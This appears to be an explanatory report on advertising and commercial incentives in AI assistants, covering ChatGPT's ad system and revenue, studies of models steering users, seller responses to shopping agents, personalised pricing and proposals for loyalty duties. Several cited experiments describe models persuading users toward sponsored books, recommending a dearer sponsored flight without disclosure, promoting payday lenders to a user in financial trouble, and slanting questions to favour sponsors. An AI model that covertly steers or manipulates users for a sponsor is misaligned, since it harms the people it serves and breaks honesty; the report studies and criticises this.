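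OpenAI's ad revenue was running at $100 million a year in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*. In May OpenAI opened a self-service tool that lets small businesses buy ads without a salesperson. By 31 August the annual rate had reached $1 billion, from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That figure is the current pace projected over a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion from ads.

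Advertising was still a small part of OpenAI's income. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was heading for more than $40 billion in total annualised revenue, and the $1 billion from ads is at most a fortieth of that. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so ads bring in less than a dollar per user per year, though many of those users see no ads. A Go subscription brings in $96 a year. While ad revenue is this small, OpenAI can put users' trust ahead of advertisers' wishes without losing much revenue. But it had a target of $2.5 billion in ad revenue by the end of 2026, and keeping its promise to put users first will mean giving up more money if that business keeps growing.

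OpenAI may also have to make its ads more effective to keep advertisers. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that an advertiser would have to pay about $0.26 per click on a ChatGPT ad to get the same return as it gets from Google. The one account whose price was known had paid $1.72 per click. One account is thin evidence, and advertisers often overpay while they try something new. But if the gap is typical, OpenAI will have to charge less or find ways to make more users buy. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI also turned to two advertising technology companies to help fill unsold ad space.

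*More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (Hale, 2026) describes a deal that lets Amazon's advertisers buy ChatGPT ads too. The deal dates from September 2026, the same month TechSpot reported that Amazon planned to block OpenAI's shopping agents. Amazon was evidently more willing to let its sellers advertise to ChatGPT users than to let ChatGPT compare its prices.

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published on 16 September, announced a test of Sponsored Agents. Someone who clicks on an ad can ask an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser about the product's specifications or uses. Choi (2026), a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24, writes that the test covers some American advertisers. OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats. But one click within the same app still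 moves the user from an assistant that is supposed to be on their side to one that works for the seller.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of the process:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to look for matching ads.
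2. A language model trained for the task reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Further checks remove ads that are irrelevant, break the rules or have used up their budget.
4. An auction picks the winner and sets its price.
5. A separate model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below ChatGPT's reply.

The system can also draw on a user's past chats if the user has left personalisation on. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Such auctions usually score each advertiser by multiplying its bid by a measure of relevance. Suppose one advertiser bids $4 per click with a relevance of 0.5, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the lower bidder wins. It pays $2.50 per click (2.0 ÷ 0.8), the smallest bid that would have matched its rival's score.

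Weighting by relevance protects users from ads that have nothing to do with their question, but it doesn't favour the cheapest product. If one click in ten leads to a sale, a shop that makes $40 on each sale can bid up to $4 per click, while a rival that makes $15 can bid only $1.50. Between two equally relevant ads, the user sees the one from the shop that makes more per sale. In its February announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI had said only that it would show the most relevant ad first.

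### What OpenAI promises

In January OpenAI set out five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The most important for bargaining power is "answer independence", under which ads must not influence ChatGPT's answers and must always appear separately with a clear label. OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, to let users turn off personalisation, to keep offering an ad-free paid tier, and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Free-tier users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

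The technical design supports the first promise. If the model that writes the answer never receives the ad, the ad can't influence it. But advertisers' money could still influence answers outside the ad system. For example, OpenAI could train future models on which answers led to clicks, or favour shops that pay it a fee on each purchase. OpenAI's documents contain no evidence that it does either. The principle says that answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you", which would rule out both, but the explicit ban mentions only ads.

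OpenAI can also change its rules. In January it said that ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. According to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), by August the company was accepting some ads for health and financial products and had revised its ad rules four times since March. Accepting these ads doesn't necessarily break the January promise, which covered where ads may appear, not who may advertise. Still, the number of revisions suggests that users should treat the details as provisional.

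### What other providers say and do

Anthropic promises to keep conversations with Claude free of ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares several companies' official positions as of May 2026. Anthropic's is the strictest, ruling out sponsored links beside a conversation, advertiser influence on answers, and product placements the user hasn't asked for. Anthropic also ran Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Forrester expects the pledge to be temporary because OpenAI's chief executive changed course on ads after ChatGPT had a large audience, and Anthropic could do the same.

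Google's approach to advertising differs by product. It shows ads above, below and in some countries inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and chooses them through its existing ad auctions. Retailers can also present special offers in the shopping comparisons of AI Mode, Google's conversational search, according to Seer Interactive's *What Marketers Should Know About AI in the Ecommerce & Advertising Landscape* (2026). But Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026). This is a much weaker commitment than Anthropic's.

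Several large providers, including Microsoft (in Copilot) and OpenAI, keep paid ads separate from the model's answer and show them next to it with a label. Most experiments on steering instead study cases where the model itself does the selling.

### When the assistant does the selling

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of eBooks to choose one from a real catalogue of Kindle titles, which they would then receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The two experiments, whose hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance, covered five conditions:

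| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| As above, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought the system had promoted, and the detection score is the average share they got right. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

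Moving the sponsored books to the front of the chat made little difference compared with the search page. People's choices changed when a model argued for particular books, and all five models were about equally effective. Labels barely helped, and the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was small enough to be chance, even though these participants had read a warning beforehand. OpenAI's current ads, which appear below the answer, are closer to the second row of the table than to the third. A Sponsored Agent could be closer to the fourth, because it is a labelled conversation partner that a seller pays for, although a user who clicked on an ad has asked to hear from that seller.

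Salvi and colleagues also tried to measure whether persuasion left people with a book they wanted less. After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Participants then learned which books were sponsored and could change their minds. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. It fell by 1.2 points in the search page condition, which could easily have been chance.

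This is mildly reassuring, but the study's design made harm unlikely. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the rest, and participants paid nothing for any of them. Real sponsors may instead be the sellers with the highest margins. Participants also chose between a book and $1 before opening the book, so their choice is only a rough measure of how well it suited them.

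Steering could be profitable even if every user who noticed it left. In the basic persuasion condition, 22.3% of participants said they had noticed any bias. If each user were worth $100 to a provider and that share left, the provider would lose an average of about $22 per user, so steering would still be profitable if it earned more than that. When the model hid its intent, only 14.6% said they had noticed bias. Real users might learn to spot steering over months of use, which a single shopping task can't show.

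### Recommending the dearer flight

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu et al., 2026) tested whether models would recommend a product that was plainly worse value. The system prompt described the model as a booking assistant for a travel site that had a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines, and a user asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another airline's flight, on a similar schedule, for $500 to $700. Most of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight.

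*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ten openly downloadable models and two older OpenAI models from the original study. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 17% to 81%. The typical price gap was about $750, so travellers who always took the advice would have overpaid by roughly $350 on average.

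In a second test, the user named the cheaper airline and asked to book with it. The ten models still brought up the sponsored alternative in 42% of cases, and did not clearly disclose the sponsorship in 72% of those cases. In a third test, the system prompt contained an instruction to promote three payday lenders, and the user said they were in financial trouble. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten others did so in 95.8% of trials.

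Maier and colleagues then looked for a defence that an ordinary user could use. The best was a prompt of roughly two dozen words that asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten models, and from 53% to zero for the two from OpenAI. When the table showed both prices side by side, the models recommended the cheaper flight.

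The remedy works only if the user thinks to ask for a table, and the table can include only offers that the assistant has received, so it will omit the cheaper flight if the provider withholds it. Comparing prices also does little for someone whom the assistant is sending to a payday lender, when the best advice may be not to borrow.

The exact percentages may not be reliable. The replication at first found that models recommended the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time, because the AI judge that classified the answers had run out of room to reply. GPT-4o also recommended the sponsored flight less often than in the original study, 45% of the time instead of about 71%, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model between the two studies. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026, so the tests are a poor guide to how the newest models would behave.

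### Steering through a question

An assistant can also influence a choice through the questions it asks before making a recommendation. Suppose one pair of headphones has excellent sound, another is very comfortable, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, comfort or battery life?" A user who cares most about sound, then comfort, then battery life truthfully answers "comfort." The assistant recommends the second pair, which fits that answer, but the user would have preferred the first.

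*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested whether an assistant can steer simulated shoppers through the question it asks. One model asked a single question, and a second model, which didn't know who the sponsor was, made the recommendation. When the first model asked a neutral question, the second recommended the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. That share did not change when Li told the first model that the platform would benefit from selling the sponsored product but that it should remain helpful. The share rose to 70% only when Li told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's. That instruction left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

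In Li's test, the explicit instruction steered the model, but the mild one changed nothing. Information about a sponsorship was therefore not enough to sway Li's model, though it was enough to sway most models in Wu and colleagues' flight test. The difference may be because Li used a newer model, or because slanting a question takes more deliberate effort than picking a flight. Li's test used only 40 cases built from one template, so it can show that this kind of steering is possible but provides little evidence of how often it would occur.

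It would also be easy to miss. An AI judge that checked whether each recommendation fitted the shopper's answer approved all 20, although five had left the shopper noticeably worse off. When the same judge checked instead whether the question the shopper was asked had covered the important differences, it flagged all 20. An auditor would therefore need to see the whole conversation, not just the final recommendation.

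### Ads that the software reads

An assistant that carries no ads can still encounter them on the pages it visits. Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, let AI agents shop in a mock online store and varied what each listing displayed. The agents tended to avoid products with a "Sponsored" tag and to favour those with the store's own endorsement. Avoiding sponsored products protects users from paid placement, but a marketplace could still steer the agents by endorsing the products that earn it the most.

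Labelling paid promotion doesn't always make models less likely to choose the product. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 medical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The effect may differ from that of a shopping tag because a tag only marks a product as paid for, while an advertisement also gives the model reasons to choose it. The result is a strong argument for keeping ads away from the model that writes the answer, as OpenAI says it does.

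Paid material is harder to keep out when it looks like ordinary information. According to IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, *TIME* has created versions of its articles for AI software to read, which include information that brands pay to place there. The magazine can label this information as sponsored, but the label may be lost when an assistant condenses several sources into one recommendation. Perplexity has reportedly blocked the sponsored material. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines another route, tool servers that deliver ads directly to agents. In these cases, advertisers' payments can influence what an assistant recommends to its user, even if the assistant's provider doesn't intend this or earn anything from it.

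### What outsiders have found in real products

In the experiments on persuasion, flights and questions, researchers wrote the instructions that made the models steer users. The experiments show that a provider could easily do the same and that users would often miss it. None of them found ChatGPT or any other consumer assistant changing its answers to suit an advertiser.

Studies of the real ChatGPT have so far focused on the ads themselves. Search Engine Land's *Study* reports that SE Ranking, which sells search marketing software, entered 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States and found ads on about 26% of them. About one in seven of those ads didn't match the topic of the prompt. SE Ranking's earlier research found ads on 29% of such queries in Google's AI Mode.

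Researchers Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts to see who gets which ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, accounts representing people on lower incomes were more likely to see ads. The sample was small, and OpenAI was still expanding the ad program. But people who can't afford an ad-free tier already see more ads than those who can, and showing more ads to the poorer users of the free tier would widen that gap.

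Checking the answers for bias is much harder than counting ads. OpenAI reports that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. But most of Salvi and colleagues' participants didn't notice even active persuasion, so trust would stay steady whether or not the answers were biased. Bias might not noticeably lower the quality of the answers either. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had chatbots weave ads into their replies, and performance on certain benchmarks fell by only about 2%.

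Outsiders could compare an assistant's answers before and after a brand starts advertising. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a mattress brand in 20% of relevant answers before the brand advertises and 27% afterwards, while similar brands that don't advertise go from 20% to 22%. The extra five points would suggest that advertising influenced the answers, but they wouldn't prove it, because companies often advertise just when they launch a better product or get good reviews, and OpenAI may update the model in the meantime. Comparing free accounts with ad-free ones has a similar weakness, since the tiers may not run the same model.

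Such a test would probably reveal a large bias towards advertisers if researchers asked enough questions. But anyone without the provider's records could miss a slight bias, or one that worked through the questions an assistant asks. Stocker and Lehr consider better measurement essential for this reason. For now, providers are best placed to see whether their assistants steer users.

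## How sellers respond when some buyers have assistants

Once many customers have assistants, sellers can raise the advertised price, shift charges between prices and fees, rewrite their contracts or charge different people different amounts. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* cites a field experiment in which a tool that showed shoppers the full price removed most of what hidden fees had cost them. But an experiment on individual shoppers can't show how sellers would respond if half their customers had such a tool.

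People without assistants could gain or lose. When some people began comparing life insurance online, prices seem to have fallen for many others too, because insurers competed by cutting a price that everyone paid. But when an assistant cancels a hidden fee, its user stays with the same seller and pays less, and the seller may try to recover the money from its other customers.

### How a fee can move into the price

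Say a car rental company spends $80 on each rental. It advertises a rate of $68 and adds $12 for extras unless the customer cancels them online. If nobody cancels, everyone pays $80 and the company breaks even. Then assistants start cancelling the extras. If the company keeps the $12 fee and still only breaks even, its rate has to rise with the share of customers who have assistants:

| Customers with assistants | Advertised rate | Assisted customers pay | Others pay |
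|---|---|---|---|
| None | $68.00 | – | $80.00 |
| 10% | $69.20 | $69.20 | $81.20 |
| 50% | $74.00 | $74.00 | $86.00 |
| 90% | $78.80 | $78.80 | $90.80 |
| All | $80.00 | $80.00 | – |

Sellers recover what customers with assistants save by charging other customers more. The first users save the most, and the savings disappear once everyone has an assistant. If poorer households got assistants last, they would pay for richer households' savings in the meantime.

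A rival could break this pattern by advertising $80 with no extras, which is a better deal for anyone now paying $86. It would win those customers only if they compared total prices, and people who miss a $12 fee may not make that comparison.

### A simulated car rental market

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* tested this idea in a simulated car rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, all played by language models. Sellers advertised cars at about $70 a day, below their costs of $80, and made up the difference with two fees. Renters paid up to $15 if they returned the car without refuelling, a task software could not do for them. They also paid up to $12 for extras preselected on the booking page, but an assistant could cancel these online.

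The market ran for eight periods without assistants, then for another 24 after half the renters got one. Sellers couldn't tell who had an assistant, but they could change their rates and fees, hide the fees in the small print or make cancelling harder. The researchers also ran copies of the market in which sellers could change nothing, to separate the effect of the assistants from the effect of the sellers' response.

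When sellers' behavior was held fixed, an assistant saved its user $13.70 a day. Once sellers adapted, the saving fell to $8.70. Of this, $5.00 came from a lower bill and $3.70 from avoiding failed bookings, which sometimes left unassisted renters spending $120 on taxis. The sellers' changes hardly affected the saving from avoiding failed bookings.

Unassisted renters read the terms on 83% of days but cancelled the extras in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant with permission to cancel raised the on-time cancellation rate to 97%, and one that only gave advice and reminders raised it to 93%.

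Sellers raised their daily rates by about $4.40 and cut their fees, charging no fee about a fifth of the time. They recovered about 55% of the fee revenue they would otherwise have lost, though the margin of error runs from 24% to 86%.

The fee cuts protected people without assistants, because a seller that drops a fee drops it for everyone. These renters paid the higher rate, but the share of their rentals on which sellers billed them for the extras fell by 30 percentage points. Their spending rose by only $0.38 a day, on a total of about $100, though the true change could range from a fall of about $0.60 to a rise of $1.30. A simpler version of the market, in which buyers and sellers followed fixed rules, had predicted a rise of $3.60.

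The $0.38 average combines the first ten markets, where unassisted renters paid $1.71 more, a difference just large enough to rule out chance, with the next twenty, where they paid $0.28 less. Prices were still changing when the simulation ended.

### When people without assistants pay more

The researchers ran seven versions of the market, changing which parts language models played, which models they used and who set the fees. Unassisted renters generally did worse in versions where sellers relied more on fees. In the version with fixed rules, unassisted renters paid $12.70 a day in fees before any renters had assistants, and their total spending then rose by the predicted $3.60. When a different company's model played every role, fees were low from the start and unassisted renters ended up saving $4.70 a day. Only these two results were clear enough to rule out chance.

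In another test, sellers learned that pricing software would set their fees. They then charged no fees 89% of the time, up from 19%. Assistant users' savings fell from $10.40 a day to $5.10 because there was little left to cancel. The savings on hidden fees that an assistant provider advertises may therefore disappear as more people use its product.

Sellers can also keep a fee and stop assistants from cancelling it. When customers had to cancel by phone, assisted renters cancelled in time on at most 13% of rentals. Few sellers in the main simulation tried this, but their customers were unusually careful. Between 0.1% and 1% of real online shoppers open the terms, according to tracking data the paper cites. When the researchers replaced the renters with ones who read nothing, half the sellers obstructed cancellation and unassisted renters paid an estimated $5.60 more. That estimate could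 be due to chance, but it suggests the main result is too reassuring about real people without assistants.

### An assistant that shortlists and an agent that chooses

Assistants can also change prices by affecting which products compete and how buyers weigh them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* models a market with a top, a middle and a basic product. A platform hosts two of the three and takes a commission on their sales. Shoppers see only those two unless they use AI, which lets them reach all three. The AI may be an assistant that shortlists the best two for a particular shopper to compare, or an agent that chooses one for the shopper to accept or decline.

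The model assumes that people comparing two products pay too much attention to whichever attribute differs more in proportion. If one coffee machine is five times as good as another but costs ten times as much, the price stands out and shoppers give too little weight to quality. An agent that chooses for them doesn't make this mistake.

In this example, a thousand shoppers differ in how much they value coffee machines. Their valuations are spread evenly, from zero for every machine up to $500 for the top one, $300 for the middle one and $100 for the basic one. The machines cost nothing to produce. The platform hosts the top and basic machines, and shoppers who compare them count quality at half its true value.

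1. Without AI, the top seller's most profitable price is $100 plus half the basic machine's price, and the basic seller's is a tenth of the top machine's price. Both conditions hold at $105.26 and $10.53.
2. An agent brings in the middle machine, which becomes the top seller's closest rival. The quality gap between them is half as large, but the agent gives quality its full weight instead of half. These two changes cancel out, so the top seller's best price is still $100 plus half its closest rival's price.
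3. The middle seller's best price is a quarter of the other two prices added together, and the basic seller's is a sixth of the middle price. All three conditions hold at $115, $30 and $5.

The top machine therefore becomes dearer even though it faces a new competitor, because that competitor charges $30 and the old one charged $10.53. Shoppers fare very differently depending on what they used to buy:

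| Bought without AI | Bought with the agent | Shoppers | Average change in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Top | 526 | −$9.74 |
| Basic | Top | 49 | +$75.27 |
| Basic | Middle | 214 | +$44.08 |
| Nothing | Middle | 86 | +$20.33 |
| Nothing | Basic | 75 | +$3.75 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 50 | 0 |

In total, consumers gain 7%, and the sales on which the platform earns commission rise by 14%. But more than half the shoppers lose, because they pay more for the same machine as before. The platform could do even better by hosting the middle machine instead of the basic one. Shoppers would buy the same things, because the agent can reach all three machines either way, but the sales that earn commission would be 29% higher than without AI.

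A shortlisting assistant on the same platform would instead lead both hosted sellers to cut their prices, and consumers as a group would gain at the platform's expense. Some shoppers could still end up worse off, even if their shortlist included the best product at a lower price than before. Suppose a shopper values the top machine at $250 and the middle one at $150, and used to buy the top one for $105, a gain of $145. The shortlist now shows the top machine at $90 and the middle one at $35. Because the shopper counts quality at half its value, the top machine seems to offer a gain of $35 and the middle one a gain of $40. The shopper picks the middle one, for a true gain of only $115.

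If the platform hosts the top and middle machines instead, a shortlisting assistant can raise the prices of both. The middle seller may stop competing for bargain hunters and focus on shoppers who are comparing its machine with the top one, so the top seller faces less pressure to keep its price low.

| Platform hosts | Assistant shortlists | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Top and basic | Consumers gain, platform loses | Any result is possible, including gains for both |
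| Top and middle | Both gain, or one gains and the other loses | One gains and the other loses, or both lose |

In the model, these losses occur even though the AI has perfect information about each shopper's tastes and always ranks products in the shopper's interest. Each seller also charges everyone the same price.

### Contracts that confuse an AI buyer

The computer memory sellers on Pricewatch made their offers hard for people to compare, and sellers may be able to make offers hard for software to compare too. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, simulated two sellers of subscriptions with setup charges, usage allowances and conditional credits. Each seller chose a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three ways to write the same terms: stating them plainly, reordering the clauses, or quoting annual and per-100-unit figures that the buyer had to convert. The buyer was a small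 language model with 8 billion parameters.

Ning gave the buyer two kinds of help. In one version, the model wrote a formula for each contract's total cost, and a program calculated the totals and picked the better deal. In another, the model received the correct totals and made the choice itself. Ning tested both on every combination of offers, then worked out which offers sellers would make if they knew how each buyer behaved:

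| Buyer | Best choice across all offers | Buyer's gain after sellers respond |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the contracts unaided | 57.9% | −1.1 |
| Uses a calculator | 84.0% | 32.9 |
| Receives verified totals | 68.6% | 53.1 |

The buyer with the calculator chose more accurately but ended up with less. The calculator's arithmetic was correct, but the model sometimes gave it the wrong formula. In one case, the model left out some charges and calculated the contracts' costs as 129 and 162 instead of 166.80 and 288. It chose a contract that left it 60 better off, when the other would have left it 121.20 better off.

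Sellers could profit from these errors. In one comparison, where a rival reordered its clauses and charged a markup of 4, a seller with the same markup earned 28.2 by reordering its own clauses and 17.7 by writing plainly. When the buyer had verified totals, sellers did best with no markup. Most of the buyer's extra gain, 14.5 out of 20.1, came out of sellers' profits.

Sellers would have no reason to complicate their contracts if a buyer never made mistakes, so better models should reduce the problem. Ning's result is also uncertain, because the advantage of verified totals ranged from −13 to 34 when Ning drew new samples of contracts and repeated the calculation. Ning also assumes that the totals are free and always correct, but in a real market somebody would have to produce and check them. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to judge assistants only by how well they choose among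 today's offers.

### Checking more sellers, and checking them more closely

An assistant can contact more sellers than a person would and ask each of them more questions. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) model these changes separately in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, using the example of customers looking for a caterer. In their model, later customers learn from earlier customers' enquiries and purchases. Easier enquiries help customers in the long run, partly because people are less likely to give up on a good caterer after a few disappointing results. Customers also gain from easier enquiries when prices are flexible, at least when the caterers that remain in use are equally good.

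More thorough enquiries can make customers worse off. Suppose two caterers each have a suitable menu for 80% of customers, but can meet the date and allergy requirements of only half of those customers. If agents check only the menu, a caterer that passes has a rival that also passes 80% of the time. If they check everything, the rival passes only 40% of the time. A caterer that passes is then more often the customer's only option, so it can charge more. Customers avoid unsuitable caterers, but Lucier and colleagues prove that the higher prices can outweigh this benefit.

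Thorough checks can also damage the information that customers share. If a marketplace records only whether a caterer passed or failed, a caterer that was fully booked looks the same as one with the wrong menu. After a few unlucky failures, customers may stop contacting a suitable caterer, so nobody discovers the mistake. In a simulation with 15 firms, 5,000 customers and the most thorough checks, an average of 13.3 firms were still worth contacting at the end when the marketplace recorded which check had failed. When it recorded only a pass or a fail, the average was 6.7, and customers gained about 17% less. People without assistants who relied on the same records would also lose good options.

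Sellers might also pay for an agent to inspect their products. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (Candelas, Immorlica and Lucier, 2026) models sellers who do this with tokens bought from a platform. Suppose a sale earns $10 and an inspection costs the seller $2. A seller with an 80% chance of suiting the customer expects to earn $8 and will pay, while one with a 10% chance expects $1 and won't. An agent can therefore treat a larger payment as a sign of a better match. The platform earns most by setting a token price at which agents inspect more products than is worthwhile overall. This moves some of the surplus from sellers to consumers and the platform.

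That result depends on every seller earning the same amount from a sale. If the seller with the 10% chance earned $100 per sale, it would expect $10 from an inspection and could outbid the better match. The model also leaves out product prices, which sellers might raise to cover the cost of tokens. Most of the researchers who wrote these two papers work at Microsoft.

### Prices set for one person

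A seller that knows enough about a customer can set a price for that customer alone. Suppose a product costs 60 and three buyers value it at 70, 90 and 110. If the seller must set a single price, it does best at 90, where it sells two, makes a profit of 60 and leaves the third buyer with a gain of 20. If it knows the most each buyer would pay, it can charge them 70, 90 and 110, make a profit of 90 and leave them no gain. The first buyer can now buy the product, which is the main argument for personalised pricing, but gains nothing from it here. If all the buyers could see a rival offer at 75, the second and third would gain 15 and 35.

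An assistant can find that rival offer, but it can also help the seller work out what its user would pay. A search for "headphones" reveals little about a buyer, whereas a user may tell an assistant about their job, budget and deadline, and the assistant may pass some of this on. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) tests what a seller could infer from talking to an assistant. A buyer's agent talks to a headphone shop's agent, which has been told not to bring up budget. A separate model then reads the transcript, without seeing a price list, and estimates the most the buyer would pay. A real shop could add this step before making an offer. In the haggling experiment that Stanford HAI described, many buyer agents revealed their budget when the seller asked.

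Shops could also set prices according to whether a customer has an assistant. The sellers in the rental simulation couldn't do this, but real shops can if agents identify themselves, as Amazon wants them to. A shop could then offer low prices to agents that compare prices and higher prices to everyone else. People without assistants would no longer benefit from other people's comparison shopping.

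The clearest evidence of individual pricing comes from markets where people negotiate, such as Canadian mortgages. Much less is known about how often online shops set personal prices, or how much their customers lose as a result. In *FTC warns retailers about AI-powered personalized pricing*, Broderick (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, issued the warning in October. The article lists location, browsing history and past purchases among the information that can help determine a price.

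Since November 2025, New York has required businesses covered by its law to disclose, next to the price, when they set it with an algorithm that uses the customer's personal data. The notice doesn't have to explain which data the business used or what other customers would pay. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* therefore argues for limits on harmful uses of data and more control for consumers, as well as disclosure.

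Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut recently went further than disclosure by restricting the use of shoppers' personal data to set what they pay, according to Associated Press' *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026) supports an outright ban in California. In Law360's *How State Actions Are Reshaping Surveillance Pricing Risk*, lawyers at Steptoe advise businesses to examine how they use customer data in pricing as states step up enforcement.

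A disclosure may be more useful to an assistant than to a person. An assistant that sees the notice can check other shops, or request the price again without logging in, in a few seconds. A shopper without an assistant would have to do this by hand.

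## Ways to keep an assistant on its user's side

Knowledge of what a user would pay is valuable to the assistant's provider as well as to sellers. The earlier formula compared the provider's gain from steering a user (s) with the chance that the user leaves (q) times the profit then lost (V). A legal penalty adds another cost. If r is the chance that a regulator catches the provider and F is the fine per user, steering pays only when

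s > q × V + r × F

If a provider gains 10 by steering a user who is worth 100 to it, and 5% of such users leave, it loses 5 per user on average and comes out 5 ahead. If a regulator catches one case in a hundred, the fine must exceed 500 per user to make steering unprofitable. Proposals to keep assistants loyal change different parts of this calculation. Banning payments from sellers reduces the gain from steering, making it easier to switch increases the share of users who leave, and better testing increases both that share and the chance of being caught.

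### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary must by law put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. Balkin (2015) argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* that some online companies should owe their users similar duties over the data they hold. The blog post *Fiduciaries* (2020) quotes Balkin's later explanation that people depend on companies that use their data to predict and control what they do.

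Lina Khan, who later led the FTC, and David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019). Their *Symposium*, a summary for a law blog, uses Facebook as the main example. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. The company's paying customers are advertisers, so it would have little reason to put users first unless the law also changed how it makes money. Khan and Pozen feared that a duty of loyalty would distract lawmakers from Facebook's market dominance, which they saw as a main source of the harm.

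Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that the company would owe one duty to its users, while its directors would owe a separate one to shareholders. Delaware, where these companies are incorporated, requires directors to keep the company within the law even if breaking it would be more profitable. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock have shareholders and already owe duties to the investors they advise. Tuch adds that a strong temptation to exploit customers is often the reason to impose such duties, and that forcing a company to change its business might be a good result.

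Tuch's answer about directors is convincing. The objection about business models still matters, but more for some assistants than others. A provider funded by subscriptions could accept a duty of loyalty without changing how it earns money, while one funded by sellers' commissions might have to give up much of its income.

Khan and Pozen pointed out that doctors give individual advice and need private information to do it, whereas Facebook mainly connects people and doesn't need to track them across the web. An assistant is much more like a doctor in this respect, because it gives individual advice and may need to know its user's budget. But a duty that covers only data would be too narrow, because an assistant could keep all its user's secrets and still book a needlessly expensive hotel.

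### Why agency law does not settle the matter

The law already requires a human agent, such as an estate agent, to be loyal to the client. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* quotes a standard American definition, under which agency arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. Software doesn't meet this definition because it isn't a person and cannot agree to anything.

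The company behind the software could agree to act as the user's agent, but Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, think courts are unlikely to treat the company as one either, because the user doesn't directly control it. They therefore see agency law as a model for new legislation. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity shows the same difficulty. Treating the assistant as a tool helped Perplexity get access to Amazon, but it also means the assistant has no duty of loyalty to its user.

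Marks is more hopeful in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, arguing that a fiduciary duty can arise from how a company markets and designs an AI system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how far people rely on it. The company that deployed the system would owe the duty. On this view, a provider whose assistant promised to put the user first would find it harder to argue that it had only supplied software.

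Companies can also promise loyalty by contract, but the largest ones had not done so in the spring of 2026. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that April. None accepted duties of loyalty, and all used warnings and limits on liability to shift much of the risk of relying on the assistant to its users. Paying for a better tier generally didn't change this.

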